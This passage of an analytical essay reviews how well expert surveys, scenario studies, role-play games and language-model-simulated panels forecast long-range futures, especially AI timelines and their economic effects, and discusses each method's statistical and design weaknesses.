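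The questions in Tetlock's study covered periods of 1 to 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his book on the study in 2005. His "long-term" results mostly concern three to five years. People often cite them as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had expected from that claim.

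In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and his colleagues revisited long-range forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had estimated the chances that particular states would acquire nuclear weapons, and that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster at longer ranges on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

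This is probably because a nuclear weapons programme takes many years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, so a specialist can name the few states that might succeed. But borders can change suddenly when a state collapses, as the Soviet Union did three years after the first set of forecasts.

This is some of the best evidence that expertise can help over 25 years, but it has two weaknesses. First, both kinds of event are rare. If 5% of countries see their borders change in 25 years, someone who always answers "no change" will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the countries. Second, the comparison depends on a handful of events. Tetlock and his colleagues recalculated it for alternative histories and found that an Iranian bomb before 2022 would have increased the specialists' lead, while a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

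### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known series of expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive comes from AI Impacts, a small research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. The fourth survey took place in December 2024 but came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives its main results.

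| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years away | Even chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2059 date comes from the preliminary results in Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and later publications also give 2060. The date moved by two years between the first two surveys, then by 12 or 13 years in the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT.

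Each respondent links several probabilities to years. The researchers fit a curve to each respondent's answers and take these dates from the combined curves, not from the middle answer in each survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, states that respondents had to assume science would continue without major disruption, a condition that news reports often omit. A respondent who expects a war over Taiwan or a long ban on training new models should therefore ignore it when answering, even though it would delay the real date.

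The wording of the question changed the answers more than eight years of news did. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the last column should show roughly the same dates as the third. In the 2024 survey, the last column shows 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 in the third. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to notice the conflict, and the researchers do not fully understand what causes it. Neither date deserves much trust, whichever question comes closer to what the respondents believe.

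Reviewers also mix up definitions when they compare surveys. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That much easier definition comes from an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which was conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reposted online in 2025. Its overall median forecast was 2040, nearly the same date that researchers in 2024 gave for a far harder achievement.

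The AI Impacts respondents are not a representative sample of everyone who works on AI. For the latest survey, the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received replies from about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those invited by mistake. Company researchers now publish less at those venues, so people at the leading laboratories are probably under-represented. The first two surveys drew on only two venues, so part of the shift in 2023 may come from asking a wider group. The latest answers were 21 months old when the results appeared.

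### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped lead the 2026 survey of economists, also runs a standing panel of AI experts and checks their forecasts as they come due. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert, surveyed in April and May, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

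The condition changes what 2050 means. If a single expert held both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

so 2050 is earlier than the year by which such an expert would give AGI an even chance. That year is when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. A headline stating that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore overstate their view.

The panel's date for AGI is later than the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make AGI arrive earlier. The panel also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents and had seen much more capable systems. The dates do not show that opinion moved later, because the two groups contain different people and the panel had to allow for disruptions within its 80%.

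### Forecasts of AI test results

Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked within a few years, and many experts have underestimated the scores. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of school competition problems. Their central forecast was 12.7%, and the actual figure was 50.3%. They also forecast progress on making image recognition resistant to deliberate deception, which was somewhat slower than they expected.

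The Forecasting Research Institute later examined a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Specialist knowledge helped here, though the experts were also too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent test results suggest the Institute's median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

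The four results are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because the same improvement in language models caused all of them. A forecaster who did not anticipate it in 2022 would have been wrong on every test.

A forecast is not always wrong when the event happens early. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an even chance by 2028 that AI could build a payment website from scratch or download a language model and fine-tune it. Coding agents could do much of this by 2026. Someone who gives an event an even chance by 2028 also gives it a substantial chance by 2026, so only many events happening early would count against such forecasts.

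The forecasters behind *AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, since events in 2025 moved more slowly than their story.

### What recent errors imply about 2050

It is tempting to look at the AI Impacts dates, which moved earlier three times in a row, and conclude that the true date must be earlier still. But a consistent forecaster cannot expect to revise a probability in a known direction. If $P_t(A)$ is the probability that a forecaster gives event $A$ today, then today's average expectation of tomorrow's probability has to equal it:

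$$E_t[P_{t+1}(A)] = P_t(A)$$

Someone who says 50% today and is certain of saying 60% next year should already be saying 60%. If nothing else changed, the median date should move slightly later each year that the machines do not arrive, because the earliest possible dates will have passed. The shift to earlier median dates therefore reflects news about AI. It justifies a further adjustment only if experts absorb such news too slowly. The test results provide some evidence that they do, but the surveys cannot confirm it because different people answered each time.

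A test score measures a much narrower ability than doing every job. The Olympiad gives a system clear questions and a few hours to answer them, while a hospital manager deals with incomplete information, colleagues who disagree, and consequences that take years to appear. If experts were wrong about mathematics, they may have been wrong about management too, but they may also have had good reasons to expect that AI would take longer to do a manager's job.

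Rapid progress can stop for reasons that are not evident from earlier successes. The first Moon landing came twelve years after the first satellite was launched in 1957, a pace that would have surprised most experts at the time of the launch. The United States then cut its spending on space, and nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972, though a forecaster who had learned from the earlier surprise might have expected cities there by 2000. AI's recent progress has also depended on fast-growing spending, and that growth could slow. Unlike space travel, AI already earns large revenues and may speed up its own development, so it might avoid a similar halt. A forecast for 2050 depends on which of these effects is stronger, and test results from 2022 to 2026 are not enough to determine that.

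Tetlock's results suggest that experts may forecast some parts of AI development better than others. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so specialists can follow them much as they follow nuclear programmes. New training methods may be harder to forecast because, like border changes, they can appear with little warning.

Forecasts about AI use at work will show how accurate the experts are on a subject closer to the economy of 2050. According to Portfolio, the Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%.

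## Why the studies treat AI so differently

AI is missing from some of the seven cases, and in others it takes over the world. Two cases have two rows each in the table because the studies in each treated AI differently.

| Case | Published | Horizon | Experts | Method | Role of AI | Does AI vary between scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's forecast | 1964 | About 2014, with a sketch of 2100 | 82 respondents, over half with ties to RAND | Delphi by post | Mostly tool | No, one picture for each date |
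| Millennium Project, year 3000 | 2000 | 3000 | Scientists, social scientists and futurists | Two-round survey, then stories by two authors | From absent to independent actor | Yes |
| Millennium Project, work in 2050 | 2018 | 2050 | 298 in the first survey | Real-Time Delphi, then stories | Agent to independent actor | Yes in who controls it, hardly in when it arrives |
| *Global Trends 2040* | 2021 | 2040 | Mostly scholars of politics and economics | Workshops and three questions | Tool in two scenarios, absent in three | Barely |
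| *Global Strategic Trends* | 2024 | 2055 | Over 10,000 people, fields not published | Trends, then stories based on two political axes | Absent from the scenarios | No |
| Climate pathways | 2017 | 2100 | Climate researchers, demographers, economists | Two axes, then computer models | Absent | No |
| Growth forecasts before ChatGPT | 2018, 2021 | 2100, 2300 | Economists | Percentiles and statistical models | Absent | No scenarios |
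| Growth forecasts with AI | 2026 | 2050 | Economists, AI experts, superforecasters, public | Percentiles under three rates of AI progress | Tool to agent | Yes |
| Scenarios that begin with AI | 2023–2026 | About 2027 to 2032 | AI specialists and officials | Morphological analysis, yes-or-no questions, a single story | Agent to independent actor | Yes |

### Four explanations

The growth forecasts fit the idea that studies reflect the technology of their time. The economists who forecast growth in 2018 and 2021 answered no questions about AI. By 2026, three years after ChatGPT, Karger and colleagues had built a whole survey around AI. But the year explains much less about the other studies. A RAND questionnaire from the early 1960s included a question about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and in 2000 Gordon imagined robots that came to dominate people.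 The climate narratives of 2017 and the British defence pathways of 2024 are more recent, yet they leave AI out.

Methods that favour medians, consensus or past data can push unusual ideas aside. Gordon and Helmer, for example, replaced the item about the most significant intelligence with a narrower one on which the panel agreed more closely. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) lists groupthink and conservatism among the risks when experts from several fields explore the future together. He adds that government consultations with experts tend to avoid subjects with high uncertainty or disagreement, which may be the ones that most need attention.

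The Millennium Project's study of 2050 counts against this explanation. It used a Delphi survey and published averages, yet all three of its scenarios contain AGI, and in one of them nobody controls it. Its authors wrote the scenarios after the survey and could go beyond the averages. The National Intelligence Council calculated no medians, yet AI hardly matters in its scenarios.

Treating technology as one driver among several helps to explain why AI is mostly missing from the scenarios in the two security studies. Both studies have chapters on AI, but their scenarios centre on political questions. The year-3000 study is the exception, because machines escape human control in three of its six stories even though the two factors closest to AI ranked only sixth and ninth out of 19.

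The *sponsor's purpose and choice of experts* also matter. Climate researchers chose axes that suited climate policy, and British officials wrote their first AI scenarios for a summit on AI. But the Ministry of Defence's pathways omit AI even though it expects to buy more autonomous weapons. Inviting people who know about AI doesn't ensure that a study covers it either. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had co-written a 2014 book about how intelligent machines would change work, sat on the Resources for the Future panel, but none of the panel's questions were about AI.

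AI has a role in the studies whose organisers included a question about machines before anyone wrote scenarios or made forecasts. RAND had an automation panel, the Millennium Project asked about increasing intelligence, and Karger and colleagues defined three rates of AI progress. AI has little or no role in the studies that started from other questions. This pattern fits the table better than any of the four explanations, but it is partly circular, because people who already care about AI are more likely to ask about it. Seven hand-picked cases are also not enough to separate causes that tend to occur together, such as a recent date and a sponsor interested in AI.

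### The dispute over probabilities

In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained that the IPCC's emissions scenarios had no probabilities, which left readers to guess how likely dangerous warming was. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped develop the scenarios, replied that social developments cannot be repeated like experiments. They feared that probabilities would give expert opinion false authority. Scenario builders still disagree about whether to assign probabilities.

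Schneider's side can point to a simple calculation. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if a scenario came true. Leaving aside any special fear of large losses, the precaution is worthwhile if the scenario's probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A retraining scheme that costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage is worthwhile if the probability of that damage, $p$, is above 5%. A planner without a probability cannot make this comparison. Nor can anyone later score the planner's judgement, which was Horowitz and Tetlock's complaint about the American reports.

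The same calculation shows when false precision does harm. In the 2026 survey, economists gave rapid AI progress an average probability of 14.0%, which sounds more exact than their answers justify, since a quarter of them said 6.7% or less and another quarter said 20% or more. This disagreement hardly matters for the £100 million scheme, because at least three quarters of the economists gave a probability above its 5% threshold. If the scheme cost £300 million, the threshold would be 15%, and the economists would be divided over whether the probability exceeded it. Publishing the spread of answers with the average would let planners see whether the disagreement affects their decision.

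The other worry is that planners who are given probabilities may focus on a single future. Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and say that preparing for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones. They offer this as a lesson from experience, not a tested result, but the danger is real. The economists gave their most likely scenario, moderate progress, an average probability of 47.4%, so by their estimate a planner who prepared only for that scenario would more likely than not be preparing for the wrong future.

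When scenarios are published without probabilities, people may still treat the middle one as the likely one. The new emissions scenarios have no assigned likelihoods, yet four of the seven use the pathway called "Middle of the Road". Sarma and colleagues also point out that a government official and an investor can accept the same forecast and still decide differently, because they have different aims and tolerate different risks. That is a good reason to publish probabilities and let each reader decide how to act on them.

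However, it does not make sense to assign probabilities to some scenario sets. The five British defence pathways, for example, are such detailed stories that an expert would give each a probability close to zero and leave most of the probability for futures that nobody wrote down. By contrast, the three rates of AI progress cover every case without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

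*Conditional forecasts* are a compromise. Experts forecast growth, for example, separately for each scenario $S_i$, and anyone can combine the answers with their own probabilities for the scenarios:

$$E[G] = \sum_i P(S_i)\,E[G \mid S_i]$$

Treating the economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 as averages, a reader who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 20%, 45% and 35% would expect growth, in per cent, of

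$$0.20 \times 2.0 + 0.45 \times 2.6 + 0.35 \times 3.3 \approx 2.7$$

compared with about 2.5% using the economists' own probabilities. The reader can repeat this whenever AI advances faster or slower than expected, without a new survey.

The compromise has two weaknesses. Only one scenario will happen, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. A conditional forecast also does not measure the effect of a policy. Suppose governments usually sign AI treaties after serious accidents. Experts might then correctly judge further accidents more likely in a world with a treaty than in one without, even if the treaty itself prevents accidents. A minister who read the two forecasts as cause and effect would reject a useful treaty. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking experts to assume that the two worlds are identical until the day of the decision.

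Conditional forecasts still seem better than either side's position for AI over the next few years. They work best when a scenario is based on something observable, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, because people can then agree on which scenario they are in.

### Does plausibility remove discontinuities?

Consistency checks leave more room for sudden change than they may appear to, because they examine a single moment and not the route to it. In the invented cross-impact example, the two self-consistent combinations differed in both cooperation and the management of technology. Changing only one of these makes the combination inconsistent. That world could settle in either state but not halfway between them, so a move from one to the other might be sudden. Similarly, general collapse passed the consistency test in Homer-Dixon and colleagues' model of 2040.

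The method cannot describe the break itself. Ross and Ross acknowledge that cross-impact balance identifies stable states of a system, and they write that modelling a change in the rules that hold the system together would require fundamental extensions.

Plausibility tests do more damage because they concern the route. In their own study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross screened out pathways that improved and then slid back, pathways that left most of the change until late, and any with "large discontinuous shifts that lack a credible narrative". Whether a narrative seems credible depends on what the judges already believe. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites a finding that readers tended to reject predictions that did not match their own, but accepted historical events that they would have dismissed as predictions.

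Computer models can also leave out sudden change. In *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios*, Pereira, Gibson and colleagues catalogued 197 models that researchers use to study the future of the climate, nature and the economy. Integrated assessment models, which turn the climate pathways into emissions, often treat a whole country or region as one rational decision-maker and have limited capacity to simulate abrupt changes. Pereira and colleagues argue that current scenarios therefore mostly explore change within existing institutions. They want to add fairer and greener societies to the models. The omission of those societies is a different gap from the omission of AI, but it has a similar cause.

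The plausibility test gives reviewers a reason to challenge weak steps, such as the secret plot in Gordon's Robot Empire, so dropping it would not solve the problem. A better safeguard is to publish the rejected futures with the reasons for rejecting them, as the Centre for Future Generations did in part.

### Role-play

In a role-play, people act as governments or companies and respond to one another, so nobody has to judge the whole story in advance. Avin compared fiction, surveys, workshops, games and other ways of exploring AI's future, and concluded that realistic role-plays based on data receive too little attention. He helped create one such game, so he is not neutral.

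Avin and colleagues argue that role-play suits situations in which several decision-makers are in conflict, their options are poorly understood, and large changes are likely. The development of AI fits this description. Their early games had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. To encourage surprises without losing realism, they advised players to make about one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. One game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a basic income, and China preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had also built AGI, and sources in the game were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

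Inventing a surprising world is easy, so the important question is whether role-play makes forecasts more accurate. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested this on real conflicts whose outcomes the participants did not know. In Green (2004), *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, he compared three kinds of forecast for eight conflicts:

| Who made the forecasts | Number of forecasts | Correct |
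|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| People acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

Armstrong's *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) reviewed an earlier study with similar results. In conflicts between people with opposing roles, role-play was right 61% of the time and game theory 28%, which was no better than chance. He thought the study's design had favoured game theory, so the true gap might be wider. Experience did not make up for the lack of interaction. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

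Acting out a conflict seems to help people forecast decisions, while merely imagining it does not. According to Avin and colleagues, both experts and novices forecast badly when researchers asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. But Green and Armstrong (2011) reported in *Role Thinking* that novices who acted out nine conflicts together predicted the real decisions with 60% accuracy.

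This is better evidence than most scenario methods have, but a hundred forecasts about eight conflicts are closer to eight observations than to a hundred. Five of the eight conflicts in the 2004 study also came from earlier research, so the similar percentages are not independent confirmations. And the participants had to predict a decision in a dispute already described to them, not how technology would develop over twenty years.

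*Intelligence Rising*, which Avin helped to create, is a role-playing game about AI. Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024 and summarised them in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025).

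When teams made their research public, companies almost always began to race. The few agreements to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly often broke down because somebody secretly defected. Late in a game, one side often led in AI while the other led in hacking, and a single theft of research could change who was ahead. A two-axis workshop might miss that kind of reversal because it comes from two rivals' separate choices rather than from one trend.

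However, some of the patterns come from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies pull ahead unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. Their observation that companies usually outpace governments is therefore weak evidence about real governments. The rules also fix the order of technical advances and place radically transformative AI at the end, so the games cannot show whether or when such AI is likely to arrive.

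The choice of players matters too. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 8 entirely online and none in China. The teams playing China's government and its company effectively acted as one, which may reflect either Chinese politics or how outsiders imagine it. The three people who drew these lessons also designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

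Role-play is probably better than a plausibility review at anticipating how rivals will react to a shock, but it has no demonstrated advantage in predicting the shock itself. It is also poorly suited to studying AI as an independent actor, because the teams represent governments and companies, nobody plays the AI, and a dice roll usually decides whether the most advanced system is safe.

### Expert panels simulated by a language model

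Ross and Ross propose replacing or supplementing the human experts in a scenario study with a language model that plays every member of the panel. They tried this on Germany's energy transition to 2050, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One of the two authors works at Google.

The model simulated five experts, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society, and the European and global context. It was instructed to have them argue and not agree too quickly, but also to reach a single consensus on each item. In these roles, it chose 15 drivers with three states each, which allows about 14 million combinations, then filled in the cross-impact scores and rated its confidence in each one from 1 to 5.

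A computer program used the scores to simulate 10,000 paths in five-year steps. Where the panel had been less confident, the program varied the scores more, and it increased the variation towards 2050. It also ran two kinds of stress test:

- random changes to the scores themselves, to see whether a combination remains consistent if the panel was slightly wrong
- random pushes during each simulated path that could tip a driver into a different state and partly carry over into the next period

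Next, the model played ten interest groups, including industry, trade unions and households, which compared four of the paths and chose one. Finally, it played three modelling specialists, who turned that path into figures for energy models.

In most of the simulated paths, Germany moves towards net-zero emissions by 2050. The chosen path makes little use of hydrogen and keeps the carbon price flat until 2040, then raises it sharply in 2045. Public support for the transition grows by 2030 and falls in the last five years. These results depend partly on the instructions, because Ross and Ross told the simulated interest groups to prefer paths that reach net zero unless they could justify an exception.

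Ross and Ross say that simulating experts takes days instead of months. Poorer countries could also afford it. The study kept over 250,000 words of transcripts, far more than most human workshops record, in which a critic can look up the reason for any score. But it has no human panel for comparison, so it does not show that the simulated experts' judgements are any good.

Nor does it show that they are independent. For judgements with the same spread and an average correlation of $\rho$, a panel of $n$ members reduces random error only as much as

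$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent members would. If $\rho$ were 0.2 for five human experts, they would be worth about 2.8 independent ones. If it were 0.9 for five characters played by one model, they would be worth about 1.1. These correlations are illustrative, but a high value is likely when one system writes every part. An argument between two of its characters may bring up useful considerations without adding any information the model lacked.

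Running 10,000 paths does not solve this problem. If half of them end in a certain state, the margin of error on that share is only about one percentage point, but that margin reflects only the simulation's randomness. The stress tests vary the scores around the panel's own values, so if the model's score for one driver's effect on another is far too low, most of the paths will contain much the same error.

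These difficulties are greater when the subject is AI. The model may reproduce the gaps in a literature that has often left AI out. Its developer, which profits from some futures more than others, also trains it in how to discuss AI, including the dangers of systems like itself. Human experts from AI companies have the same conflict of interest, but organisers can limit their number or leave them out, as the Centre for Future Generations did. Ross and Ross suggest using different models to play different experts. This would help somewhat, but the models would have learned from many of the same texts and come from companies with similar interests.

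Researchers could test simulated panels by giving them and human panels the same questions about events after the models' training ended. They would need to record each member's answer before any discussion, so that the correlation between members' errors would show how many independent opinions each panel contained. For AI, suitable questions might include next year's test scores, electricity use in data centres and the number of serious incidents. Until someone runs such a test, a simulated panel is more useful for finding drivers that a human panel has overlooked than for giving a second opinion on how likely the human panel's scenarios are.
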